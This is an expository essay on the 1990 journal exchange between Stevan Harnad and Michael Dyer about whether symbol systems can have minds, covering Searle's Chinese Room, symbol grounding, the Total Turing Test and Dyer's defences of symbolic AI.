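# Stevan Harnad and Michael Dyer's 1990 exchange on whether symbol systems can have minds

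## The dispute before 1990: the Chinese Room and Harnad's first paper on it

In October 1990 the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* printed three papers in a row on whether a computer could have a mind simply by running the right program. Michael Dyer, an artificial intelligence researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, defended symbolic AI against two critics, the philosopher John Searle and the Princeton psychologist Stevan Harnad. In *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors*, Harnad (1990) replied that Dyer was reading his own interpretations into the machine, and Dyer then answered him. Harnad and Dyer disagreed about whether a machine understands its own words when they make perfect sense to the person reading them.

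### Symbols, programs and minds

The dispute depends on a narrow, technical sense of the word "symbol". Suppose a card lists four rules for replacing pairs of marks: ○○ becomes ○, ○● becomes ●, ●○ becomes ●, and ●● becomes ○. Someone given the row ●●○● and asked to work from the left until one mark remains will write ○○●, then ○●, then ●. They only need to tell the marks apart by shape, and they can do this without having heard of numbers. An onlooker may read ○ as "even" and ● as "odd", which makes the card a correct table for adding even and odd numbers. Another may read the marks as "positive" and "negative", which makes it an equally correct table for multiplying positive and negative numbers.

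A symbol system is a device that manipulates tokens by their shape alone, and whose tokens and manipulations people can interpret systematically. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, adds conditions that he takes from the theory of computation. The rules must be written out in tokens, and the tokens must combine into longer strings whose interpretation holds together across the whole system. A thermostat does not meet the first condition. One can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but that rule is not written anywhere inside it. A programmed computer meets all the conditions.

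Computationalism is the view that having a mind is a matter of running the right computations. Its defenders also hold a general principle about computers, called implementation-independence, that the same program has the same relevant properties whatever physical device runs it. Something physical has to run the program, but it can be a computer or a person with pencil and paper. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, recalls that this once seemed to help with the mind-body problem. People find it hard to see how a mental state could be nothing more than a physical state of the brain. Computationalists could reply that people were right to find this hard, because a mental state is a state of the program, and the physical details of the hardware are irrelevant.

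### Searle's Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) attacked the position he called "strong AI", which holds that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but any reader who is asked will answer no. Schank's program could give the same answer because it drew on stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

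Searle imagined doing the program's work himself. He is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which looks like squiggles to him because he knows no Chinese. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first batch by their shapes, and a third, with rules for handing certain characters back. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the characters he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. With practice and good enough rules, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Searle retold the story in *Scientific American* in January 1990, this time with the rules in a book. In this version, he receives symbols that mean "What's your favorite color?" Without knowing that the conversation is about colours, he consults the book and passes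 out symbols that mean he likes blue best but is also fond of green.

People also pass him stories and questions in English. From outside, his English and Chinese answers look equally good, but he knows what only the English words mean. As far as Chinese goes, he has everything that a computer running the program has, and he understands nothing. Searle concludes that no computer understands Chinese merely because it runs that program. He calls what is missing intentionality, the property of thoughts by which they are about something.

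Searle had tried the Chinese Room example out on AI researchers before publishing it, and he labelled their replies by where he had heard them. The systems reply, from Berkeley, has lasted the longest. Its defenders grant that the man in the room does not understand Chinese, but they argue that he is only one part of a larger system that includes the ledger of rules, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols, and that the whole system does understand.

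Searle answered by having the man memorise the rules and all the symbols and do every calculation in his head. He could even work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him and he still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't either. An opponent might say that the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, and that the Chinese one understands without his knowing it. Searle replied that the two are nothing alike, because the man knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, but in Chinese he knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". The only reason to think the Chinese subsystem understands, he argued, is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough was the point in dispute. He added that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, it would be hard to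 deny that his stomach understands, since one can also describe it as processing information.

A group at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera and motor-driven limbs. Searle replied by imagining himself in the computer's place inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching symbols by their shapes as before.

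Searle also made an argument about simulation that does not depend on the room. A computer simulation of a five-alarm fire will not burn down the neighbourhood, and a simulated rainstorm will not drench anyone, so he saw no reason to think a simulation of understanding would understand anything. He considered the mind a biological product, like milk or the sugar that plants make, and nobody expects a program to produce milk or sugar. He accepted that machines can think, because brains are machines and they think. Something built of other materials might think too, in his view, if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and he left it to experiment to find out which materials have them.

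### The Turing Test and other minds

The man in the room passes the Turing Test (TT) in Chinese. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. A machine passes if people can't tell its written conversation from a person's. Harnad calls it the pen-pal test and reads it strictly, requiring the machine to keep up the correspondence with anyone, for as long as a lifetime.

The usual reason for accepting such a test is the other-minds problem. Nobody can directly check whether anyone or anything else has a mind because, as Harnad puts it in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, the only way to know would be to be the other body. In daily life, people judge by how others behave. Some of Searle's critics at Yale argued that since we know other people understand Chinese only from their behavior, we must also credit a computer with understanding if it behaves the same way. Searle thought this changed the subject,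 because he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand. The Chinese Room was meant to show that understanding cannot be a program plus the right output, because a man can have both without understanding Chinese.

Harnad had more sympathy for the Turing test. He thought people were Turing-testing one another all the time. When readers of Usenet, a network of public discussion groups, pressed him on this in 1986, he granted that passing did not guarantee that a model of the mind was the true one, and added that physicists have no such guarantee for their models either.

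### Harnad's first paper

Harnad edited *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the journal that published Searle's article together with 27 commentaries, and felt that, as editor, he could not join the debate. By Harnad's own account, the article had not impressed him. He thought that an inert program obviously understands nothing, but that a running one might well be part of something that does. He eventually wrote a critique, *Minds, Machines and Searle* (Harnad, 1989), and published it in the journal that would print his exchange with Dyer a year later. Before then, he had gone onto Usenet to argue against Searle, but found the other objections there so poor that he spent his time defending him. When he protested to Searle that they were really opponents, Searle replied that Harnad agreed with him on the essential point, and Harnad came to see that Searle was right about this.

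Harnad and Searle agreed that understanding cannot consist only of running a program. Harnad found this so obvious that he took it for granted and focused on where he thought Searle had gone wrong. He set out his objections in the preprint's summary, which he posted to Usenet in *Searle, Turing, Symbols, Categories* (Harnad, 1986), three years before the paper appeared.

Harnad first considered simulation, and agreed with Searle that a simulated airplane does not fly. But he argued that simulation is a way to test a theory, and that a successful simulation must capture every functional property a working airplane needs. A real airplane built from that theory would then have the causal powers as well. Harnad therefore expected that a computer could simulate a correct theory of the mind, even if a mind is more than a computer program.

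Harnad also thought that Searle made too little of performance as evidence. Any set of data fits more than one theory, and a "toy" program that can only discuss restaurants might work in ways that have nothing to do with how people work. But as a model is required to do more of what people do, fewer rival theories can account for the same abilities. Studying the brain would not remove the need for models, since researchers can understand the brain only by modelling it too.

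Searle and his opponents both assumed that language could be modelled on its own, apart from seeing and handling things. The man in the room, for example, deals only with written characters. Harnad's deepest objection was to this "modularity assumption", as he called it, and he pointed out that nobody had tested it. A machine might need a person's other abilities to converse like a person.

This led him to the argument about transducers, devices that turn one form of energy into another, such as light sensors and motors. A robot needs them to see and act. A program can calculate what a light sensor would do, but the calculation does not respond to light, so symbol manipulation cannot carry out transduction. To show that the robot understands nothing, Searle would have to do everything it does and report that he still understands nothing. If he uses the robot's own cameras and motors, part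 of the robot's work happens outside him. If he takes their place, he is really seeing and acting, and can hardly report that no seeing is going on. Searle's reply to the Yale group had the first problem, since the camera did its work before any symbols reached him.

Richard Rush, a Usenet reader, suspected that the argument depended on the meaning of "symbol". It did, and Harnad replied that he meant arbitrary tokens that are manipulated by their form and interpreted by us. The image that an object casts on a sensor is not that kind of token, because physical resemblance and causation tie it to the object without any need for convention. Harnad also argued that if the robot's surfaces cannot be symbolic, there is no reason to assume that everything between them is. The right design might mix symbolic and nonsymbolic processes throughout, as he believed the brain does.

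He therefore proposed a harder test, the Total Turing Test (TTT), which also requires a robot to act on real objects as a person can. Another Usenet reader, G. L. Sicherman, guessed that the candidate would have to tie its shoelaces, drink coffee and sit at a desk looking busy, which is roughly right. A machine that only manipulates symbols could in principle pass the TT but could not pass the TTT, and the Chinese Room applies to any such machine. People already use the TTT on each other, since we meet most other people in person. A stricter test could require the same neurons and molecules as a person, but Harnad, summing up his 1989 case a year later, thought that the TTT already narrowed the range of possible theories as much as any science can expect. He conceded that even a perfect match down to the molecules would not prove that the robot had a mind.

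### The dictionary

If the symbols in a computer get their meaning from the people who interpret them, where do the symbols in a person's head get theirs? Harnad illustrated the problem with a dictionary. Suppose you had to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters you looked up would lead only to more strings. Harnad thought this hard but perhaps not hopeless. People who decipher ancient scripts do something like it, but they can draw on a first language and their experience of the world. He thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a *first* language this way, and that was closer to what symbolic AI required of a computer. Symbol grounding means connecting symbols to the things they stand for without relying on an outside interpreter.

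The standard answer from defenders of the symbolic approach, including the philosopher Jerry Fodor, was to connect the symbol system to the world "in the right way". Harnad thought this answer skipped almost the whole problem of cognition, which is to pick out the objects that symbols refer to, using the patterns those objects produce on the senses. He thought no set of peripherals plugged into a finished symbol system would solve that problem.

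Harnad's own sketch starts from the senses. A person looking at horses forms internal copies of the shapes they cast on the retina, and these are enough to tell one horse from another. To call something a horse rather than a mule or a donkey, the person must also have learned which features of those shapes set horses apart. "Horse" then names a category that the person can pick out unaided. Once enough names are grounded in this way, the person can learn others through language. For example, somebody who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence what a zebra is. Harnad suggested that a likely mechanism for finding the features is a neural network, which learns from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units.

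## Dyer's defence of symbolic AI

Dyer had built the kind of programs that Searle attacked. He wrote his doctoral thesis at Yale, with Roger Schank on his committee, about BORIS, a program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, Paul's wife Sarah wants a divorce, so he writes to Richard, an old college friend who is a lawyer. They meet for lunch, where Richard spills coffee on Paul. Richard drives him home to change, and Paul finds Sarah in the bedroom with another man. When asked why Sarah lost her divorce case, BORIS answered that she had committed adultery, although that word does not appear in the story.

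BORIS filled such gaps from stored knowledge, as Schank's restaurant program did, but it used many more kinds of knowledge at once. *In-Depth Understanding* (Dyer, 1982) describes structures for goals, plans, emotions, favours, legal disputes and common planning mistakes, such as closing the barn door after the horse has escaped. As BORIS read each word, it started small procedures that searched this knowledge and connected what they found to the story so far. It had a vocabulary of about 300 words. It could handle a second divorce story only after Dyer added some knowledge and rules, and it then took about 20 minutes to read the story and answer some 30 questions. Dyer granted in his preface that only people could yet appreciate the significance of a complex narrative.

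Dyer moved to UCLA in 1983 and supervised more ambitious programs. *Prof. Michael G. Dyer HomePage* lists OpEd, which read short editorials on economics and answered questions about their authors' beliefs, and THUNDER, which read ironic stories and made moral judgements about the characters.

In *Intentionality and Computationalism* (1990), Dyer restated Searle's and Harnad's arguments and answered each one. He defended what he called a working assumption of AI, that a mind can exist as a running computer program. He also defended the Turing Test and set five conditions for it. One teletype connects the testers to a computer and another to a person. Both candidates try to convince the testers that they are the person. The testers know this, and know that one candidate is a computer. They can talk about anything, for as long as time allows. The computer passes if the testers split about evenly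 over which is which. Dyer thought it essential that the testers know what is going on, because otherwise they might accept whatever they read and never push the machine to its limits.

Dyer used "intentionality" more loosely than Searle, to mean knowing what one is doing or talking about, and sometimes knowing that one knows.

### An expert on numbers

Dyer began by addressing the complaint that a computer multiplies 7 by 9 and gets 63 without knowing what numbers are. He agreed that this is true of an ordinary computer, but he thought programmers could already build a different sort of system, which he called COUNT.

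COUNT would consist largely of schemas, packets of stored information that each describe one concept and link to others. They would cover numbers, adding, counting and the difference between a numeral and the quantity it stands for. Some would hold facts, such as that 4 is even, and others would hold conditions, such as that counting objects requires pairing them with the numerals in ascending order. COUNT would also record its own past, including the last time it counted to a hundred. A dictionary would connect English words to the schemas, and other programs would read and write English.

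Suppose someone asks COUNT to multiply 7 by 9. It first retrieves its schemas for multiplication, for numbers in general and for 7 and 9, and uses them to recognize the question as an operation on two numbers. It then uses multiplication, 7 and 9 together as an index to its memory and finds 63, without calculating anything. The search may also turn up related memories, such as the last conversation it had about those numbers. The same schemas would help it answer questions like "What do you think of the number 63?"

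COUNT cannot help doing what its programs make it do, and it has no access to them. Dyer replied that people are in the same position, since they can't stop their neurons from firing and don't know how their brains store what they know about numbers. He added that people would no more want to discuss numbers with an isolated cluster of someone's neurons than with a pocket calculator. He thought that knowing that one knows something might just be having schemas about other schemas, with a lot of automatic processing underneath. In his view, anyone who thinks more is involved should say what it is.

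The comparison with neurons supports computationalism by removing one reason for thinking that a program could not have a mind. But it does not show that schemas are enough for a mind. Dyer's only support for that claim was his prediction that as COUNT improved, people would be less inclined to say that it doesn't know what it is doing. Searle could accept this prediction, since the people outside the Chinese Room are already convinced that whoever is inside understands Chinese.

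### The football field

Dyer then defended the systems reply, which holds that the man in the room is only one part of a larger system that does understand Chinese. He compared this system to a radio, which is made of capacitors and transistors that are not themselves radios. In a longer example, he applied Searle's method to something computers plainly do.

The adding circuit of a pocket calculator could be rebuilt with people on a football field in place of its components. A raised hand means 1 and a lowered hand means 0, so a row of people can hold a binary number. Three people with hands up, down and up make 101, which is five. Other people act as wires. Each waits a set number of seconds after the person in front raises a hand, then raises and lowers their own. If everyone follows instructions, the field adds two numbers by the same steps as the calculator, even though the people on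 it would all say they had no idea what it was doing.

Anatoly Mickevich had already used a similar scene in a 1961 science-fiction story to argue the opposite. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours passing binary numbers to one another. The next day, they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The story's hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

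Dyer's version is more convincing partly because it is about addition, which doesn't require awareness. Readers who think understanding does require awareness can accept everything he says about the football field and still reject the systems reply. But the example does show that a whole can do something even if none of its parts know they are doing it.

### A second personality

Searle had answered the systems reply by having the man memorise the rules, so that no larger system remained outside him. In Dyer's version, the man has practised so much that he follows the rules automatically, without being aware of it, and the rules produce a whole personality. The man believes in democracy and knows nothing about life in China, while the new personality is a communist who knows a great deal about it. The man answers questions in English, while the communist answers those in Chinese and can talk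 at length about what it is like to be Chinese. Dyer saw no reason to deny that the communist exists just because the man is unaware of him.

Dyer used Lisp, the programming language in which he had written BORIS, to show that one machine can have two such levels. His example was a program, written in Lisp, that answers English questions about Lisp. The Lisp interpreter, which carries out Lisp instructions, runs this expert program. When someone asks "What is CAR?", the expert replies that CAR is a function that returns the first element in a list. If they type the same question straight into the interpreter, they get an error message, because the interpreter treats "What" as a variable that has no value. The interpreter carries out every step of the expert's reply but could not give that reply itself. The expert is a virtual system, one that exists only because another system runs it. Computers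 often run several virtual systems at once by switching rapidly between them.

A lower level can therefore lack an ability that a higher level has. This does not establish that the expert program understands Lisp. Dyer credited it with "some intentional states" about Lisp, but he was arguing from his hypothesis and assuming that giving good answers from stored knowledge is a form of understanding.

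He also questioned whether the memorising man could report on the experiment at all. Someone who simulates another person so completely that he experiences being them is no longer there to comment as himself. If he can still comment, he has not fully succeeded in the simulation. Dyer saw three possible outcomes:

- **Split in time:** the two personalities take turns on the same brain, so the man is absent whenever the communist answers.
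- **Split in space:** they occupy different regions of the brain.
- **Merged:** they combine into a new consciousness that is neither of them.

After either kind of split, the brain has two minds, and people meet one or the other depending on whether they use spoken English or written Chinese. Dyer thought the man had no better claim to the brain than the communist, who might be telling people in Chinese that the man is the one who lacks understanding.

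All three outcomes presuppose that running the program creates somebody, and Harnad would add a fourth in which it does not. The split in time also depends on Dyer's change to the story. In Searle's version, the man works through the rules in his head, and if he is consciously matching squiggles to squoggles, he is still present while the program runs.

Dyer's better argument involves a tiny creature and assumes nothing about what programs can do. Suppose we read in *Science* that a tiny, highly intelligent creature controls all our neurons. It samples the inputs to each neuron, looks up the right output in a big book of instructions and sends it on. It tells us that it doesn't understand what it is doing. We would not conclude that we had never understood English. Whoever does the work may not know what the work produces, so when Searle's man reports that he understands nothing, this doesn't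 show that his work produces no understanding. The example supports the claim that a program can produce understanding less strongly, because the creature works inside a living brain, connected to eyes and ears, and nobody knows what its rulebook could do alone.

Dyer added that he thought his own brain was doing "Dyer-forming computations" 100% of the time. He said he would hate Searle to deny that he had conscious experience merely because Searle could imagine doing those computations without feeling like Dyer. But by calling them computations, Dyer was again assuming what he had to show.

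### Tornadoes and videotapes

Searle had compared a simulated mind to a simulated rainstorm, which gets nobody wet. Dyer agreed that a simulated storm is not a storm, because a tornado consists of particular substances, such as whirling air and flying debris, and a computer model contains only information about them. But he thought the comparison failed if thinking consists of manipulating patterns, because a computer could form the same patterns in a different material. Builders can similarly make a Gothic church from clay, cement or plastic, provided the bricks bear the weight and fit together in the same ways. On this view, simulating information processing is itself information processing, so a simulated thought would be a thought.

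Dyer acknowledged that this conclusion follows only if thinking is information processing. He called this the working assumption of AI and argued that, if it holds, the simulation is the real thing. He said that evidence for the assumption was accumulating, though he cited none at that point. He left it to those who rejected the assumption to find evidence that a mind requires something more.

Dyer argued that intelligence takes more than the right patterns. He imagined someone videotaping all the patterns that a computer produces while it runs an AI program, then playing them back on a television. The screen shows the same patterns in the same order, but nobody would call the tape intelligent. Unlike the computer's patterns, those on the tape do not cause one another, so the tape cannot respond to a question that nobody asked during the filming. The computer can keep producing new patterns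 because of its physical structure, and loading a program changes that structure. Two computers of the same model are therefore physically different machines when they have different programs in memory.

Dyer and Searle both thought that a mind needs a physical system with the right causal structure. Dyer found it ironic that Searle insisted on this structure while denying that a computer could have it. Unlike Searle, though, Dyer assumed that anything organised like a brain would have the brain's causal powers.

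### Words, robots and transducers

Harnad had compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Dyer replied that language programs connect each word to an internal representation, not simply to other words, and that the representations relate to one another much as the real things do. The representation of a chair has parts that stand for the chair's legs. To represent the fact that a wooden chair can leave splinters in someone's skin, the program also needs representations of materials, pointed shapes, skin and piercing. To picture a chair as people do, it would have to represent space and movement as well. Dyer argued that a machine that handled all this exactly as his brain does would know as much about chairs as he does. Its word "chair" would need to be grounded only in representations that let it behave as if it remembered seeing a chair,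 not in real chairs.

But a structure can match more than one thing, as a table for adding even and odd numbers also works for multiplying positive and negative ones. A rich network of representations would match far fewer things, which helps Dyer's case. He also said the match must be good enough for an organism to get by in the real world. This requirement would connect "chair" to chairs through what the organism does with them, which is close to what Harnad wanted. However, Dyer then dropped the real world from his account of grounding.

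Harnad had argued that no program can replace a robot's transducers. Dyer responded by imagining a program that simulates both a robot's brain and a room with a chair in it. The program calculates the signals that real sensors would have sent and supplies them to the brain. When the brain sends a command to move, the program works out the robot's new position and changes the signals to match. Dyer concluded that the robot is grounded in this room and can take the Total Turing Test there without any transducers, even if the room has a different physics from ours.

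The brain receives exactly the signals it would receive in a real room, so it is hard to see how its words could have meaning there but none in the simulated room. Harnad would answer that a simulated environment gives only simulated grounding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that if a brain had only ever been connected to a virtual world, its word "brain" would not refer to real brains. By the same reasoning, the robot's word "chair" would not refer to real chairs.

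Dyer's laboratory later built a program that learned words in a very simple world of this kind. *Learning Language via Perceptual/Motor Experiences* (Dyer and Nenov, 1993) describes DETE, a partly neural system that received words together with images on a simulated screen of 64 by 64 pixels. Each scene contained one to five coloured shapes. After training, DETE could describe a scene in words. It could also generate images from words, including a red triangle moving up, hitting a blue circle and bouncing off. Dyer and Nenov proposed that young children's words are grounded in seeing and acting, much as Harnad thought, but DETE's world existed only inside the computer.

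Dyer also argued that testers can find out whether a machine's words are grounded without using a robot. In an ordinary Turing Test, they can ask how it feels to rub an apple against one's cheek, or how the sound changes when someone splashing in the tub cups their hand and hits the water faster. They can also ask the machine to hold up its shirt with its chin and describe how much of its stomach shows. To answer, the machine must control a real body, simulate one or imagine the movements from memory. Dyer considered such questions a better test than watching a robot move about. Dogs and cats move superbly, but in his view they lack intentionality because they do not know that they know.

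Dyer's loose use of "intentionality" matters here. In Searle's sense, a dog that wants its dinner has intentionality, because its desire is about dinner. Dyer's questions do show that a written conversation can test far more than knowledge of what usually happens in restaurants. But Harnad thought a machine might in principle pass such a test by manipulating symbols alone. Dyer's questions would not expose that machine, because he let it answer them by simulating a body.

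Dyer further took Harnad to suggest that the whole brain might consist of transducers, since every neuron converts energy from one form to another. He replied that the same is true of a computer, from the keyboard through the transistors to the screen, so if transducers make the brain noncomputational, they make the computer noncomputational too. But a transistor responds to electrical signals inside the machine, and Harnad wanted transducers that respond to objects outside it. Dyer also used "computation" much more broadly than Harnad. He meant any process in which the physical patterns in a device give rise to new ones through its causal structure, while Harnad meant the manipulation of tokens according to their shape. Harnad could therefore have agreed that the brain computes in Dyer's sense without accepting that a programmed computer can think.

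Dyer briefly addressed two last objections. The first was that a mind might require living cells. He suggested that life may be a matter of organisation, so that a detailed enough simulation of molecules would be alive. The second was that no computer might be able to simulate the physical world completely. He borrowed an argument from C. Fields that quantum physics rules out infinitely precise measurement, which would let a computer match any precision that is physically possible.

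### The working hypothesis

Dyer's working hypothesis was that minds arise from the organisation of simple parts that have no minds, but he did not claim to have proved that a program can have a mind. He thought that whether anyone could build a convincing example was more an empirical and political question than a philosophical one. In his view, such systems would either persuade people to accept them or have to fight for their civil rights.

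Dyer thought it was up to the critics to show that a mind needs more than a program. He compared them to people who resisted Copernicus and Darwin because they wanted humans to be special. He also called their position "cognitive vitalism", after the belief that a special force separates living things from dead matter. This is unfair to Harnad, who was asking for physical parts such as light sensors and motors. Searle and Harnad also believed the Chinese Room had already shown that a program is not enough, so Dyer could put the burden of proof back on them only if his replies to that argument worked.

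Dyer wrote that, until someone produced a convincing argument to the contrary, we should treat any system that acts as if it knows what it is talking about as though it does. One could follow this advice and still doubt that the system understands anything. Dyer recommended it because it would keep people from mistreating alien intelligences, whether from another solar system or from an AI laboratory.

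## Harnad's reply: meaning projected by the interpreter

In *Lost in the Hermeneutic Hall of Mirrors*, Harnad argued that Dyer had mistaken his own interpretation of a machine for a discovery about it. Hermeneutics is the practice of interpretation, and the title describes interpreters who have nothing outside their interpretation to check it against. A fortune-teller who sees a sea voyage in a cup of tea leaves is in the same position. If someone asks why they should believe her, she can point out the ship, the harbour and the storm. She can keep adding details that fit, but they all come from her own interpretation.

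### Why a perfect fit is not evidence

Tea-leaves fit an interpretation loosely, while the symbols in a computer fit theirs exactly. Harnad argued that even an exact fit is no evidence of a mind:

1. A symbol system is by definition something that people can interpret systematically.
2. Anyone who has found such an interpretation therefore knows in advance that it will keep working, whatever the machine prints next.
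3. An interpretation that was bound to keep working can't show, by working, that the machine has a mind.

Harnad wanted to know whether the interpretation is correct, meaning whether the machine really has a mind. He thought there was a fact about this, even if only the machine could know it. Searle had drawn a similar distinction between the "intrinsic" meaning of a person's thoughts and the "derived" meaning of words in a book, which mean something only because people read them. Harnad found "correct" clearer than Searle's terms. The words in a book mean nothing to the book, because a book is not the kind of thing that has a mind. Asking whether a computer's symbols have intrinsic meaning is therefore the same as asking whether the computer has a mind.

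Harnad thought other researchers had made Dyer's mistake. Some had translated chimpanzees' signs into English and then found it easy to believe that the chimpanzees were talking. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had encouraged people to describe a chess program as thinking that it should get its queen out early. People rarely make this mistake about a simulated furnace because they know that it heats nothing, even though they can interpret its numbers as temperatures. Harnad argued that if a faultless interpretation could make a machine think, it could also make one produce heat or fly.

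Dyer's football field can illustrate the point, though Harnad did not use it this way. Suppose one person on the field raises a hand only when two others both have a hand up. If a raised hand means 1, this person computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If a lowered hand means 1, the same movements compute OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1.

| The two others | The person watching them | If raised means 1 (AND) | If lowered means 1 (OR) |
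|---|---|---|---|
| up, up | up | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| up, down | down | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| down, up | down | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| down, down | down | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

Someone who believed that this person was computing AND could watch for years without seeing a mistake, and so could someone who believed the person was computing OR. The absence of mistakes would not show which observer was right. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, the philosopher Oron Shagrir describes an electronic version of the example, which he credits to Ned Block and Mark Sprevak.

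Larger systems are harder to reinterpret. If the whole adding field counted lowered hands as 1, it would give the sum of the two numbers plus one, ignoring any carry off the end. That interpretation is consistent but odd. Harnad (1994), in *Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation*, treated the swap between AND and OR as a rare special case. He pointed out that if someone swapped the meanings of "true" and "false" throughout English, the rest of the language would stop making sense. So he didn't think the words of a computer that could hold a conversation could be interpreted in any way whatever. But the computer may not understand its words even if they have only one sensible interpretation, just as a book doesn't understand its own words.

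Harnad's definition guarantees less than his argument suggests. A symbol system must have some systematic interpretation, but people may not be able to interpret it as a person writing letters. A payroll program is a symbol system, for example, but nobody could read its output as a person's letters. Harnad also had to suppose that the machine passes the Turing Test, which would be a remarkable achievement. In a later blog post, *Symbols, Objects and Features*, he loosened the definition to allow that a program might be completely meaningless. His argument still holds because he and Dyer were both discussing a machine that passes the test. Having supposed that it passes, they can't treat each further sensible answer as new evidence.

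The argument removes one kind of evidence for a mind, but it does not show that the machine is mindless. A letter from a friend also makes sense only because somebody interprets it, and the friend has a mind. The comparison with tea leaves is unfair in one respect, because the fortune-teller supplies every detail herself, while the machine can give answers that its readers did not expect and could not have written.

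### Searle's Periscope

Harnad needed a separate argument to show that the machine does not understand. He called it Searle's Periscope because he thought it let people see past the other-minds problem in one special case.

Harnad argued against the view that thinking is symbol crunching, which he abbreviated to T=SC. A symbol cruncher is a physically running symbol system, such as a programmed computer. Harnad thought T=SC was attractive because computers can simulate almost anything, AI programs had already done some intelligent things, and implementation-independence had seemed to help with the mind-body problem. But implementation-independence also made T=SC vulnerable. If a mental state requires only the right program, the state is "teleportable", and anyone can have it by running the program.

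Harnad set out the argument more clearly in 2001. Suppose understanding Chinese is nothing more than running a certain program. By implementation-independence, either everything that runs this program understands Chinese or nothing does. Searle can run it by memorising the rules. He still doesn't understand Chinese and, unlike the computer, he can tell us so. Therefore the computer doesn't understand Chinese either. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Harnad drew a slightly weaker conclusion. The computer might still understand Chinese, as a stone might, but not because of its program.

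Harnad thought most objections conceded Searle's point. Someone who says that no computer could pass the test, or that the test is too weak, has given up the claim that passing it by running a program shows understanding. Someone who says the computer is the right sort of hardware and Searle the wrong sort has given up implementation-independence.

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland had compared Searle to a man who waves a magnet, sees no light and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. The magnet's waves are too slow to see, and a person working through a program by hand might likewise be too slow to produce understanding. Harnad answered that slow waves are still light in the physicist's sense, even if no one can see them. He knew of no reason to expect symbol manipulation to become thought at some particular speed.

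Harnad also considered the suggestion that Searle would understand Chinese unconsciously, just as people sometimes dial a phone number they can't consciously recall. But he thought that exchanging letters for a lifetime without knowing what any of them meant would be more like sleepwalking. By "understanding" he meant conscious understanding, which is why he trusted Searle's report.

If understanding is nothing more than running the right program, there is understanding wherever the program runs, but it need not belong to whoever runs it. Dyer thought it belonged to the Chinese communist whom the man's work brings into existence, and on this view one would expect the man to understand no Chinese. His report that he understands none counts against the claim that running the program produces understanding only if he can speak for everything his brain is running.

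Harnad thought it far more likely that the program would create nobody, a possibility Dyer had left out. He wrote that multiple personality comes from early sexual abuse, and that memorising meaningless symbols would cause only boredom and perhaps a headache. He compared his opponents to the little boy in the joke who sees a pile of manure and is sure there must be a pony in it.

This is a judgement about what is likely, and experience is a poor guide to it because nobody has memorised a program that could pass the Turing Test. Harnad accepted that he had no proof. In *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (1992), a written debate by Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, he granted that memorising the program could conceivably create a second mind. In 2001 he still thought the only plausible prediction was that it would not.

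Searle says in English that he understands no Chinese, but anyone who can read the Chinese notes he hands out will find a claim to understand it perfectly. In *Harnad responds*, a later answer to Dyer, Harnad asked which claim we should believe. He believed Searle, and regarded the notes as symbols that people merely interpret as a claim to understand. This argument shows that the notes are not evidence for a second mind, but it gives no reason to think that there isn't one.

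Harnad's reply never mentions Dyer's example of a tiny creature that runs a person's neurons. The example was Dyer's best reason for doubting that whoever does the work can tell whether it produces a mind. Harnad could have answered that the person has eyes and ears, but he would then be relying on the person's connections to the world instead of the creature's report.

Dyer could have objected that T=SC was not his view, since he thought a mind needs a physical device whose patterns cause one another, and he counted brains and neural networks as computing too. But a symbol cruncher is already a running physical device, so T=SC does not say that patterns can think by themselves. In *Computationalism, Neural Networks and Minds, Analog or Otherwise*, Dyer also described it as a working hypothesis that minds come from the organisation of matter, whatever the matter is. The Periscope needs only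 this part of T=SC. Dyer could still have avoided its conclusion by denying, as Patrick Hayes did in the 1992 debate, that a man who follows rules has the same causal organisation as a computer. However, Dyer had already accepted that the man's brain could run the communist.

### Harnad on Dyer's examples

Harnad thought COUNT, Dyer's imagined expert on numbers, only changed the subject from Chinese to arithmetic. Dyer had described its parts as "concepts" and "episodic memory", and had said it realised and decided things. Harnad pointed out that these descriptions all come from the same interpreter, so none of them can confirm the others. People can interpret an abacus as adding even though it has no mind.

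Dyer had also suggested that knowing that one knows might just mean having schemas about other schemas. Harnad replied that this would be easy to add to a system that already had simpler mental states, such as seeing or wanting, but that Dyer had not shown that COUNT had any. Harnad also thought it did not help Dyer's case that people are unaware of what their neurons do, because only something conscious can have unconscious *mental* processes. He considered the unconscious processes in a thermostat simply mindless.

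Harnad made a similar criticism of the philosopher Eric Dietrich, who had argued that symbols in a Lisp machine mean something to the machine because it looks up their values. In *Against Computational Hermeneutics*, Harnad (1990) replaced the Lisp expressions in Dietrich's text with an abbreviation for "squiggle-squiggle, squoggle-squoggle" and concluded that the machine was only using one meaningless symbol to look up another.

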